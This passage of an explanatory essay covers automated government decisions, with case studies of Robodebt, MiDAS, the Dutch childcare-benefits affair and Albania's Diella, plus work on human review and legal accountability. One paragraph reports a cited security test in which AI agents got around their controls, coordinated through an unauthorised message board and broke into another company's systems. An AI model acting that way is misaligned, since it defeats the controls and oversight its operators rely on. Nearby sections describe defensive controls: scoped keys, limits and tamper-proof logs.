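Zouridis and colleagues later reported that some caseworkers still have hidden discretion because they choose what to enter into the system. They also found that data analysts, who look for patterns that suggest fraud, have considerable freedom. Ministers and senior managers still formally approve each new application or link between databases, but they may not understand what they are approving. A Dutch parliamentary inquiry concluded that politicians and policymakers were more enthusiastic than realistic about IT. A Finnish-style deployment decision, which names the people responsible, would help a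 council only if it also recorded choices as small as the date of payment.

### The same average and a much worse year

Suppose officials decide all 50,000 of the city's cases each year, and each decision has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. They make about 1,000 errors a year. The standard deviation, which measures how far a year's total typically strays from the average, is √(50,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 31. The total falls between 940 and 1,060 in roughly nineteen years out of twenty, so the city can plan how many staff its appeals office needs.

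Now suppose that software makes no errors in a normal year but has a 2 percent chance each year of a fault that makes it decide all 50,000 cases wrongly. It also averages 1,000 errors a year, with a standard deviation of 7,000. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such fault is about 18 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰). After a fault, ten officials would need a full year to decide the cases again.

A correlated error is one fault that produces the same mistake in many cases at once. Real systems usually lie between these two extremes. If *ρ* is the correlation between errors in any two cases, *n* the number of cases and *p* the chance of error in each, the variance of the yearly total (the square of the standard deviation) is:

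*n* *p* (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

With 50,000 cases, a correlation of only 0.01 between errors in different cases raises the standard deviation of the number of errors from 31 to about 700. Officials' errors are also correlated, because officials share handbooks, training and managers. So 31 is a best case for them, though it would be unusual for all of them to make the same mistake in every file.

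Engineers can stop all the correlated errors with one correction, so the damage depends on how long the fault goes unnoticed. At 200 cases a day, software that gets every case wrong makes 1,000 errors in a week, as many as the officials make in a year. People would probably notice a total failure within days. A fault that affected only tenants with late wages could last much longer, because almost every decision that anyone happened to look at would be right.

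A second check helps less than it seems if it relies on the same data as the first. Two officials who each miss 2 percent of errors independently would both miss only 0.04 percent. But if both consult a wage register with the wrong date, the second will confirm the first one's mistake. Data also pass from one agency to another. In the Dutch child-benefit system, a municipality registers a birth, the Social Insurance Bank uses the record to prepare a benefit application, and its decision goes to another agency, which handles a means-tested supplement. In 2014 a computer made 77 percent of the child-benefit decisions in this system, which had almost 2 million claimants. Zouridis and colleagues found that staff who withdrew a decision sometimes could not delete its code and could only attach a note that it was wrong.

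### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, applied a bad calculation to hundreds of thousands of people. Benefit recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held annual figures. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software divided a person's annual earnings evenly among the fortnights of the year. If the average was higher than the amount reported for a fortnight, the Department of Human Services invited the person to show that the report was correct, and demanded repayment if they did not.

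For example, a woman earns 26,000 dollars between July and December, at 2,000 dollars a fortnight, then loses her job and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefit. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. The software spreads the 26,000 dollars over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned 1,000 dollars in each fortnight on benefit. If we simplify the rules so that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, she appears to have been overpaid by 500 dollars each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, the software calculates a debt of 6,500 dollars, although she owes nothing.

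Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight of the year, but people with steady jobs all year have less need of benefits. A summary of the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) says that many recipients had casual or intermittent work, and that ministers and senior officials should have recognised this. The scheme also went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some people had to look for payslips from several years earlier. Peter Whiteford, an academic who analysed the data for the later Royal Commission, said in the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he had warned about the method in 2017 and had thought then that the government could not possibly have used it.

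The government unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people, or roughly 4,000 dollars each. It collected about 751 million before abandoning the scheme, and later promised refunds.

The software made the calculation that the department wanted, and the department had been warned that it was unlawful. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a judgment approving a later settlement, quotes the Royal Commission's account. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which handled benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A memo to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. By March, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. Once the scheme was running, a tribunal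 repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, but the government continued the scheme.

It took years to establish how far officials had acted knowingly. In 2021 the Federal Court found little evidence that they had known the scheme was unlawful and preferred to explain it as a "stuff-up". The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled colleagues at the Department of Social Services while they prepared the proposal for Cabinet, and the other had misled the Ombudsman, who concluded in 2017 that the scheme was lawful. The Anti-Corruption Commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. It made its findings on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than a criminal court applies.

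### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in 2013 to detect fraud and run more efficiently. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that the state reviewed some of these cases and found that the system had been wrong in 93 percent of them.

The 93 percent rate may not hold for all 53,633 cases, depending on how the state chose the ones it reviewed. The Associated Press (2017) says this rate was for decisions made by the computer. Estimates of the number of people affected also differ. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives a minimum of 20,000 in its title, while an account from the Ford School (2024), a public-policy school in Michigan, puts the total at about 40,000. One person could have several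 cases. According to Michigan Public (2015), two professors who complained to the US Department of Labor said that a claimant could receive five or six notices about eligibility and then a fraud notice for each.

Part of the problem was technical. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a newspaper investigation, describes a major fault in importing data, which meant the system often accused people without all the information it needed. Complete data would presumably have prevented many of these accusations.

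But the agency had also let the software accuse people of fraud, which requires more than a comparison of records. If a worker and an employer report different amounts, at least one record is wrong, perhaps because they used different pay periods. Fraud requires deliberate deception, and an official would normally have to ask a few questions to establish that. Bridge Michigan reports that the state designed the system to operate without human oversight. Open Minds reports that the state auditor found inadequate notices, which left people unable to appeal in time. Appeals upheld the fraud finding in only 8 percent of cases, though people who appeal are probably more likely than others to have a good case.

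### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid parents childcare benefits in advance and checked their entitlement later. If a parent could not document a small part of the costs, officials often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A parent who had received 10,000 euros and lacked proof of 500 could owe all 10,000. Tens of thousands of parents got into trouble, many of them after officials had wrongly treated them as fraudsters. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that they had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and blamed lawmakers and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month.

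The authority also used a risk model to choose which applications officials should check. In 2020 the Dutch data-protection authority found that the model had unlawfully used applicants' nationality as an indicator of risk. The repayments followed from officials' and courts' harsh reading of the law, but the model helped determine who would face that reading, and made this more likely for people without Dutch nationality. A fairer model would have spread the hardship more evenly without reducing it much.

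### Faults that better software would not have prevented

An investigator can separate the causes of such failures by asking what would have happened if the software had worked as its designers intended. In Michigan, complete data would have spared many people. In the Netherlands, officials would still have reclaimed whole years of benefit over small gaps in the paperwork. In Australia, nothing would have changed, because the software already did what the department intended.

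Engineers therefore cannot detect a fault like Robodebt's by comparing the program with its specification. Someone who knows the law has to work out a set of real cases by hand, including some with irregular earnings, and compare the answers with the program's. Even this check would not have been enough in Australia, because lawyers had raised the problem before the scheme began and some officials concealed it. Concealment has to be addressed through the duties of officials and the powers of outside bodies.

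Software made Robodebt much easier to carry out, although governments made unlawful and cruel decisions long before they had computers. Without it, the government would have had to hire officials and instruct them to assess several hundred thousand people by averaging. Many of those officials would have met claimants whose payslips plainly contradicted the calculation, and some would probably have objected or quietly applied the correct method.

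### How reliable agents are

An agent that can read a payslip might have caught some of Robodebt's errors, and governments are interested in agents partly because they can handle such exceptions. In the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*, a working group of government officials argues that agents could be valuable in public services, but that their capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep them safe and trustworthy. A person sets an agent's goal and boundaries but doesn't direct each step, so they may not notice when a step goes wrong.

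METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and estimates the length at which a model fails half the time. In the 2025 study that introduced this measure, models succeeded 80 percent of the time only on tasks about a fifth as long. At that ratio, an agent that completes two-hour tasks half the time would reach 80 percent only on tasks of about 24 minutes. Newer models can complete much longer tasks, but a city needs to know the length at which an agent rarely fails.

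Even an 80 percent success rate is far too low for benefits, because the city would have 10,000 failures a year. METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks, so the results do not transfer directly to casework. A housing-benefit review is short and repetitive, which should make it easier, but it may depend on a missing document or on a tenant who describes her situation badly. The city would have to test the agent on its own files.

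Small errors also accumulate over several steps. An agent might review a claim in ten steps and get each one right 99 percent of the time. If its errors are independent and it doesn't correct them, it will complete about 90 percent of reviews without error (0.99¹⁰). To reach 99 percent overall, it would need to get each step right 99.9 percent of the time. Some of these errors would vary from case to case, like those of tired officials, but others would affect many cases in the same way. If a supplier updates the model and the new version misreads a common type of payslip, it will do so for every applicant who submits one.

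Agents may also do things nobody asked them to do. In an opinion article in the Mail & Guardian (2026), the consultant Gleb Tsipursky cites a security test by the AI company OpenAI in which agents got around their controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigators found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Because the test was about hacking, it cannot be used to estimate how often an agent would misbehave while reviewing rent subsidies. It does show that a city cannot assume agents will stay isolated just because someone configured them that way.

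### Permissions, limits and logs

Tsipursky proposes that every agent in public service should have a documented "authority budget". The budget would list which records the agent may read, what changes it may propose, who may receive information from it and which decisions need an official's approval. He also argues that the permissions should be narrow and temporary, and that something outside the agent should enforce them.

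The city can restrict the agent more safely with a digital key than with written instructions. The key opens only one tenant's file, lets the agent read her wages and save a draft, and expires after an hour. If the agent tries to stop her benefit, the payment system checks the key and rejects the request, whatever the agent has concluded. The agent cannot change other tenants' files either, which limits the damage from a malicious attachment. A written instruction such as "do not stop any payments" is less safe because the agent might misinterpret it, or a hidden command in a document might override it.

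The city can set spending limits in the payment system for agents that pay out money. A limit on each payment is not enough, because an agent that awards small grants of up to 500 euros can still spend a 100,000-euro fund in 200 payments, perhaps within minutes. The city also needs a daily limit, and a limit for each recipient so that one applicant cannot collect many small grants.

The same method can limit harmful decisions. The city reviews about eight housing benefits per working day. If reviews normally end four benefits a week, the payment system could block further terminations after ten in a week and alert an official. A fault that ended every benefit under review would reach the limit on the second day. Such a limit might have helped in Michigan, where the professors complained that MiDAS made far more fraud findings per case than officials had. It would have helped less in Australia,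 because the government expected large savings and would presumably have set the limit high enough to achieve them.

Finally, the city needs a log that the agent cannot alter. The systems the agent uses should write the log, because an agent's own account of its work is less reliable. They should record each file it opened, each request it made, each request they rejected and the version of the model. The log should be on a separate computer where the agent's key does not work. Each entry can also include a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that changing an old entry breaks the sequence of codes. If an outside auditor receives the latest code every day, even the city's administrators cannot change earlier entries unnoticed. The control tower in the United Arab Emirates records agents' reasoning as well as their actions, which may help investigators find a misunderstanding,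 though they should give more weight to the actions.

These controls restrict what an agent can do, but they do not ensure that its decisions are correct. An agent with permission to end benefits can wrongly end someone's benefits while staying within every limit. Robodebt's software did not exceed its authority, and a perfect log would have shown it averaging people's incomes exactly as the department wanted.

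## What human reviewers catch and miss

Software can stay within its permissions and still get cases wrong. The usual safeguard is an official who checks its decisions. How much she catches depends on what she sees on her screen, how long she has, how hard or risky it is for her to disagree, and whether she can change the outcome.

A reviewer checking the case of the tenant whose employer paid three months' wages at once might see only the recorded income of 4,500 euros, the limit of 2,000 euros and a recommendation to end the benefit. She can confirm with one click, but any other decision requires a written justification and her supervisor's approval, and the tenant's letter is in a separate archive. Another reviewer might see the letter beside the recommendation and be able to continue the benefit as easily as end it. A city could describe either reviewer as a "human in the loop", meaning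 a person who approves each decision, but the first has almost no chance of finding the mistake, and the extra work of rejecting the recommendation discourages her from looking for it.

### Under six minutes a file

Suppose the hypothetical city employs three reviewers who each work 1,600 hours a year. Together they have 288,000 minutes, which is 5.76 minutes for each of the 50,000 cases, or about 4.6 if they spend a fifth of their time on meetings, training and phone calls. Even if they spent all their time reading files, at twenty minutes each they could read 14,400, fewer than three in ten.

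Reviewers can do some checks in a few minutes. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites an American state where experienced caseworkers check food-benefit cases before the first payment. They took under five minutes per case when they looked only for income errors, and about 7.5 minutes for a broader check. The city's reviewers could therefore compare a tenant's recorded income with the wage register, but they would hardly have time to phone her employer and ask why the wages came late.

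Mistakes are also rare. If the software gets 1 percent of cases wrong, a reviewer who handles about 80 files a day sees, on average, fewer than one wrong decision a day. She is right to confirm nearly everything, so neither she nor her manager can easily tell whether she is still reading the files.

A reviewer can also overturn decisions that were right. If the software decides *N* cases and gets a share *e* of them wrong, and reviewers correct a share *c* of the wrong decisions but spoil a share *f* of the right ones, review reduces the number of errors by:

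*N* × [*e* *c* − (1 − *e*)*f*]

It is harder for reviewers to improve on accurate software than on less accurate software. Suppose a city's software decides 50,000 cases and gets 1 percent of them wrong. Reviewers who correct 60 percent of the 500 errors remove 300, but if they also overturn 2 percent of the 49,500 correct decisions, they add 990, and the city ends up with 1,190 errors. Their review reduces the total only if they overturn fewer than about six in every 1,000 correct decisions. If the software got 10 percent of cases wrong and reviewers still corrected 60 percent of the errors, they could overturn up to about 67 in every 1,000 correct decisions before they added more errors than they removed.

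### When people follow advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should make people doubt it. It can lead them to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or to act on wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, notes that both mistakes happen in aviation. It also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions they believed came from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Having to write a justification, as in the example above, might therefore discourage a reviewer even if her supervisor approved every request.

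*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks and asked them about unfamiliar matters, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own work. A permit official is an expert in her own work too, but a quota of 80 files a day gives her the same incentive to hurry as someone paid by the task.

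People may also follow advice only when it confirms what they already believe. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested for this tendency and for deference to algorithms in three Dutch experiments. In the first, 605 people judged a teacher after reading a prediction of the teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm and others believed it came from a human expert, but participants did not defer more to the algorithm. The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

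The third experiment, conducted after the childcare-benefits affair, involved 1,345 civil servants. They did not follow the advice selectively, and the researchers found no automation bias in any of the three experiments. This is encouraging, though the affair may have made Dutch officials unusually careful. The comparison with a human expert also shows only whether people defer more to algorithms than to experts. A reviewer who defers too much to both would still miss errors.

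The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test with people who make similar decisions at work. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned more for choosing well. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes or decided how much of a small loan to repay.

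About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a model that used both, and it favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two models equally often despite the warning. Those who decided without a model had slightly favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared but the one for Germans remained, and with the other model women were at a disadvantage. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

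But even when a model clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55 percent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. They still let some of the model's bias through, because their reasons for rejecting the advice had little to do with its flaws. A city therefore can't judge its reviewers by how often they disagree with the software.

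The experiment was artificial in some ways. Participants earned only about four to six euros on average and received no feedback on their choices. They also saw only the facts the model had used, so they had no independent evidence that could reveal its errors.

### Screeners who overrode a faulty score

Workers on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did have such evidence. They decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. In August 2016 the county began giving them a score from 1 to 20 for each call, which used public records to estimate the risk to the children. If the estimated risk was high enough, the system marked the call for mandatory investigation, and a worker who disagreed needed a supervisor's approval to override this. A technical fault then fed the model false zeros for some families, so some of the scores the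 workers saw were wrong.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores for 11,802 referrals and compared them with the hotline workers' decisions. The workers sent for investigation 66 percent of the calls marked as mandatory, but 57 percent of those marked by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60 percent of the underestimated ones for investigation and about 30 percent of the others. The social workers who then visited the families offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases and 15 percent of the others, which suggests that the hotline workers had chosen well.

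The protection was incomplete, since more than half of the calls marked by mistake still led to an investigation, compared with about 45 percent of all calls. Some of these may have been justified, because the displayed score was often only slightly wrong. The study also measures whether workers noticed bad data, so it can't show whether they would have noticed a model that was wrong about families even with perfect data.

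De-Arteaga and her co-authors think several conditions helped. The workers knew what the caller had said, information the model did not have. They could open the original records and had time to read them, and those records were correct even where the model had received a zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The study could not separate the effects of these conditions or establish whether people hired later would do as well. A reviewer who has only ever confirmed recommendations may not know how to decide a case without one.

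### When the recommendation comes with good prose

The hotline workers saw a number without an explanation. A language-model agent can give a reviewer a summary of the file, a draft decision and several paragraphs of reasons. This saves her time, but she may no longer open the documents that could prove the agent wrong.

Explanations can make people rely too much on a machine, but they reduce this over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that look for security flaws in software, reports both findings from earlier studies of people. It also cites recent work in which fluent help from a language model left people feeling they understood a lot when they had learned very little. So an agent reviewing the tenant's benefit should write "the May payment covers March, April and May" and link to the payslips, which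 a reviewer can check in a minute. A thoughtful paragraph about the household's overall circumstances would be much harder to check.

Language models can improve caseworkers' answers. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* summarises an evaluation of a chatbot for staff who guide people through American benefit programmes. The evaluation combined a randomised trial with a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. The chatbot improved accuracy by an average of 40 percent, with the largest gains in the most difficult cases, although staff tended to use it less over time. If this is a relative gain, a caseworker who used to answer half of the questions correctly would now answer 70 percent correctly.

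Software suggestions can make reviewers more accurate on average while still leading them to replace some right answers with wrong ones. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to measure how the accuracy of a chatbot's suggestions affects the accuracy of caseworkers. A city needs to know how accurate its own reviewers are when the software is right and when it is wrong. Many companies already combine software with human judgment in hiring, but Kaya and Bogers (2026) found that few studies compared the fairness of people, AI and the two together.

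### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than having no such rules. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents that call for this oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement, a term whose legal meaning is disputed.

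Green first claims that people cannot do what these policies expect. Even nominal human involvement may be enough to avoid a ban on solely automated decisions. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. London police judged a facial-recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate, and judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants. Training and explicit instructions to verify a system's output have not eliminated automation bias.

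His second claim is that the promise of oversight makes governments too willing to adopt bad systems. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that only confirms the sentences judges would have reached anyway. To improve sentences, a score has to influence them, which makes the judge's discretion a weaker safeguard than the court assumed. He adds that if an agency expects officials to override an algorithm often, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. Having a human reviewer can also shift blame from the managers who chose the system to the reviewer.

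Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a medical matching tool for claims for a benefit paid to people whose health limits their work, and says that an official reviews each case before deciding. But in its own risk assessment, the department accepts that officials might simply adopt the tool's suggestion, according to *Everything, everywhere, all at once*, an early 2025 opinion article in Computer Weekly.

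In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) extends the objection to agents that pursue goals continuously. He argues that a reviewer at the end of the process sees only the results of choices about objectives and data that someone made much earlier. An official who approved the cuts to the city's bus line one by one would see each cut but not the earlier choices that led to it.

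The Allegheny study is the best evidence against Green's first claim, and he mentions it himself as an exception. The hotline workers had evidence, time, experience and the authority to disagree, though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so for the riskiest calls. Findings since 2021 are also more mixed than those he described, particularly for experts doing their own jobs. Reviewers can be useful, but a city that gives them six minutes and a summary shouldn't assume they resemble the hotline workers.

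Good reviewers also can't correct a bad rule if their job is to apply it. An official who followed instructions to check each Robodebt calculation by averaging income would have confirmed the debt.

Green would replace the general requirement for a human reviewer with a burden of proof. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not proceed without democratic approval. This process is sensible for software that ends benefits, but for parking permits it would probably cost more than the mistakes it prevents. The city would also face the practical problem of designing a form of review that it can show to be effective.

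### Which files to read

The three reviewers have 4,800 hours a year between them and would probably catch more if they read fewer files more carefully. The city could send them the cases most likely to be wrong. Many American states already use statistical models to choose food-benefit cases for a second check. Chohlas-Wood compared this method with using a language model to read each file and flag specific discrepancies, such as a recorded wage that doesn't match the payslip. In simulations based on federal data from 2024, review by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as review using both flags and scores.

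This result comes from a simulation and depends on its assumptions about the reviewers. Chohlas-Wood assumed that a reviewer checks a flag in five minutes, that four in five flags are real and that the reviewer corrects four in five of the real errors. The reviewer would then correct one error about every eight minutes. Without a flag, the reviewer needs ten minutes to search one part of a file, such as earned income, and has a 50 percent chance of correcting any errors there. If one search in ten covered a part with an error, each correction would take over three hours on average. The advantage of flags held under a wide range of other assumptions, but it is still largely unproven that language models can find such errors.

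Neither using a language model to flag problems nor sending only uncertain cases to officials works well when the software gives a wrong answer with high confidence. If an applicant never mentions a second job, the file contains nothing about it for a language model to flag. Robodebt's software did not mark its income averages as uncertain, so a rule that sent only uncertain cases to officials might have sent them none of its mistakes.

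A city can instead have people review only the refusals, as Finnish Customs mostly does. It could mix in some files that the software would have approved, without marking them, so that reviewers don't assume the software recommended refusing every file. Most mistaken approvals would still go unnoticed.

Random samples can uncover mistakes that the software did not flag and the applicant did not notice. State auditors of American food benefits draw a random sample of households every month, re-examine the files, interview the recipients and collect new information. They count both underpayments and overpayments. From October 2027, a state with an error rate of 6 percent or more will have to pay part of the cost of the benefits. Random review is an established way to measure errors, but it corrects very few of them. If 1 percent of cases contained a mistake, the city would expect to find five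 in a sample of 500, while hundreds would remain among the cases it did not draw.

The city can also have the reviewer read the tenant's file and record her own decision before she sees the software's. Experiments cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance. The method saves hardly any labour, since she has to do the whole case herself, so it makes most sense for serious decisions such as ending a housing benefit. Because her first decision is on record, the city can later check whether she was right to change her mind after seeing the recommendation.

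Finally, the city can test its reviewers with planted cases whose correct answers it already knows, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The city might add 200 invented files a year with wrong recommendations, including one with late wages, and record how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 120, *c* in the formula above is about 60 percent for those kinds of mistakes. The city would also need invented files with correct recommendations, to estimate *f* and because reviewers who expect a trap may start to reject sound decisions. The fault in Allegheny tested reviewers in a similar way by accident, on the cases of real families. Planted cases measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes they contain, so the city should add new ones whenever an appeal or a random check reveals a different kind of error.

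The three reviewers could combine several of these methods. If the software approved 45,000 cases alone, they could spend forty minutes on each of the other 5,000, for a total of about 3,330 hours. They could spend another 1,000 hours investigating 500 randomly chosen approvals, at two hours each. That leaves about 470 hours for planted cases, training and phone calls to employers who paid their staff late.

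## Who answers in law for an automated decision

An official who ends a tenant's housing benefit uses a power that the law gives to a particular office-holder, such as a minister or the head of an agency. If software ends the benefit and nobody reads the file, a court may have to ask whether the office-holder made a decision at all. If there was no decision, the tenant may still be entitled to her money but have nothing to appeal against.

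### Decisions that nobody made

British judges faced an older version of this problem during the Second World War. In 1942 the government requisitioned a food factory. Its owner, Carltona Ltd, objected that a civil servant had made the decision and that the commissioners who held the power had never considered it. The Court of Appeal upheld the requisition in 1943 because ministers have too many functions to perform them all in person. Under this rule, now called the Carltona principle, a suitable official's decision counts as the minister's own. The minister answers to Parliament for that decision, and would also answer for choosing an official too junior to make it.

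This principle is harder to apply to software. The judges had responsible officials in mind, and a program holds no office, though one could argue that a minister can answer for a program just as she answers for a clerk. Parliament avoided the difficulty for social security in 1998 by allowing a computer to make the minister's decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. A city would need its own legal basis, since Carltona concerns ministers and their departments. English councils delegate their powers under a 1972 act that mentions committees, officers and other councils, but not software.

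Australia's Full Federal Court had to decide the status of a letter that no official had read before it was sent. In December 2014 the tax office wrote to a taxpayer, Mr Pintarich, that it would accept about 839,000 dollars, which it said included interest, if he paid by the end of January. He paid. The tax office later demanded more interest, explaining that an official had typed some details into a template for bulk letters and had not seen the letter itself.

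In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges held that the tax office had never decided to waive the interest. In their view, a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and the official had reached no conclusion. Justice Kerr, dissenting, argued that the legal idea of a decision had to be adapted to agencies' existing reliance on automated systems, and that an agency should not be able to disown something it had sent out in the form of a decision.

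The majority's test is risky for people who receive a favorable result from a computer. If the hypothetical city's software grants a café permit and the owner buys twelve tables, the city might later claim that it never decided anything. The owner shouldn't have to go to court to find out whether the judgment reaches that far. It may not, because the city intends its software to decide, whereas the tax official had not intended the computer to.

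Legislators can assign legal responsibility for automated decisions in one sentence. Australian social-security law lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the department head's own. Migration law has a similar rule and lets the minister replace some faulty computer decisions with more favourable ones. These provisions cover only particular fields. The Royal Commission on Robodebt recommended a general framework in 2023, and the government began consulting on one in 2024. But such a rule only establishes whose decision it is, and the department head may know nothing about how the software reached it.

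### Albania's virtual minister

Albania has gone further than other governments in presenting software as holding public office. The software, Diella, began as a chatbot that helped people use the state's online services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced it as a virtual minister for public procurement and promised tenders completely free of corruption.

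Radio Nacional (2026) reports that the president issued a decree appointing Rama on 12 September and another appointing his cabinet on 15 September. Both made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, Diella. According to the Bulgarian news report *В Албания заведоха дело срещу виртуалния министър*, the president signed individual decrees for 16 other ministers but none for Diella. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* records that when Rama gave Diella the floor in parliament, he explained that the decree made it part of his own responsibilities.

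Rama also said that the government was delegating only fast data processing to the software, not final decisions. Opposition politicians were unconvinced. In *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa*, published in the Spanish newspaper El País, they ask whom the police would arrest if the virtual minister made a mistake or enabled a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer.

Prosecutors soon began investigating AKSHI, the agency behind the software. They allege that its officials took bribes to rig tenders for a criminal group, which won contracts worth tens of millions of euros. The agency's director and deputy director were put under house arrest. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* reported in August 2026 that prosecutors had charged both but had not yet indicted anyone. The suspect tenders did not include the development of Diella. El País'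 *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, a wire report in a Uruguayan newspaper, adds that there was no sign that anyone had misused the platform.

Although the case is not evidence that Diella failed, it weakens Rama's argument that technology has no friends and accepts no invitations to coffee, because people still have to write the requirements for each tender. If an official describes a road-building job so that only his cousin's company qualifies, even software that scores the bids perfectly will choose the cousin's company. AKSHI is also an office under the prime minister's authority, as Tirana Times notes, so he was responsible for both the virtual minister and the agency that ran it.

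A year after the appointment, it was still unclear what Diella did. The Uruguayan report cites an investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, which could not establish Diella's role in tenders. The head of the public procurement agency told the network that the project was still in development and that her colleagues had only just finished the technical specifications. The Uruguayan report also claims that the government never named anyone as legally responsible for Diella's decisions. This seems to conflict with the decrees, but they only made Rama responsible for the system as a whole and left open who would answer to a company that lost a tender because of it.

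### What the Albanian court decided

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts of the decrees. They argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure and giving the prime minister duties found in neither the constitution nor any statute. The Court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

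The Court ruled mainly on procedural grounds. It can review general rules in the abstract, but it held that these provisions addressed only the prime minister and set no general rule. The members' complaint that the president had intruded on other institutions' powers might have raised a dispute over competences, but a fifth of the members of parliament could not bring such a dispute without showing an infringement of their own powers.

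*Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the Court's finding that Diella, the virtual minister, is a program and not a natural person with legal capacity, so the rules on who may become a minister do not apply to it. It is not a ministry either, because it has no organisation, assets or legal responsibility of its own. The Court regarded it as a tool for processing data in public tenders.

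The Court's remarks on AI in government matter more for other countries. Public powers come from the constitution and statutes and belong to the bodies that received them. *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), the fullest account of the ruling, reports that a technological tool cannot "create, expand, transfer or replace" such a power. Responsibility for anything done through AI therefore stays with the competent body or official. The Court also called for a clear legal framework, human oversight and protection against discrimination. Radio Nacional adds that it called for a way to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data.

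Under this reasoning, a ministry that awards a contract on Diella's advice answers for the award just as it would if it had used a spreadsheet. If Diella chose the winner and no official adopted the choice, the award would presumably lack a legal basis. A losing company could raise both points in a challenge to the tender, but the Court did not consider such a case.

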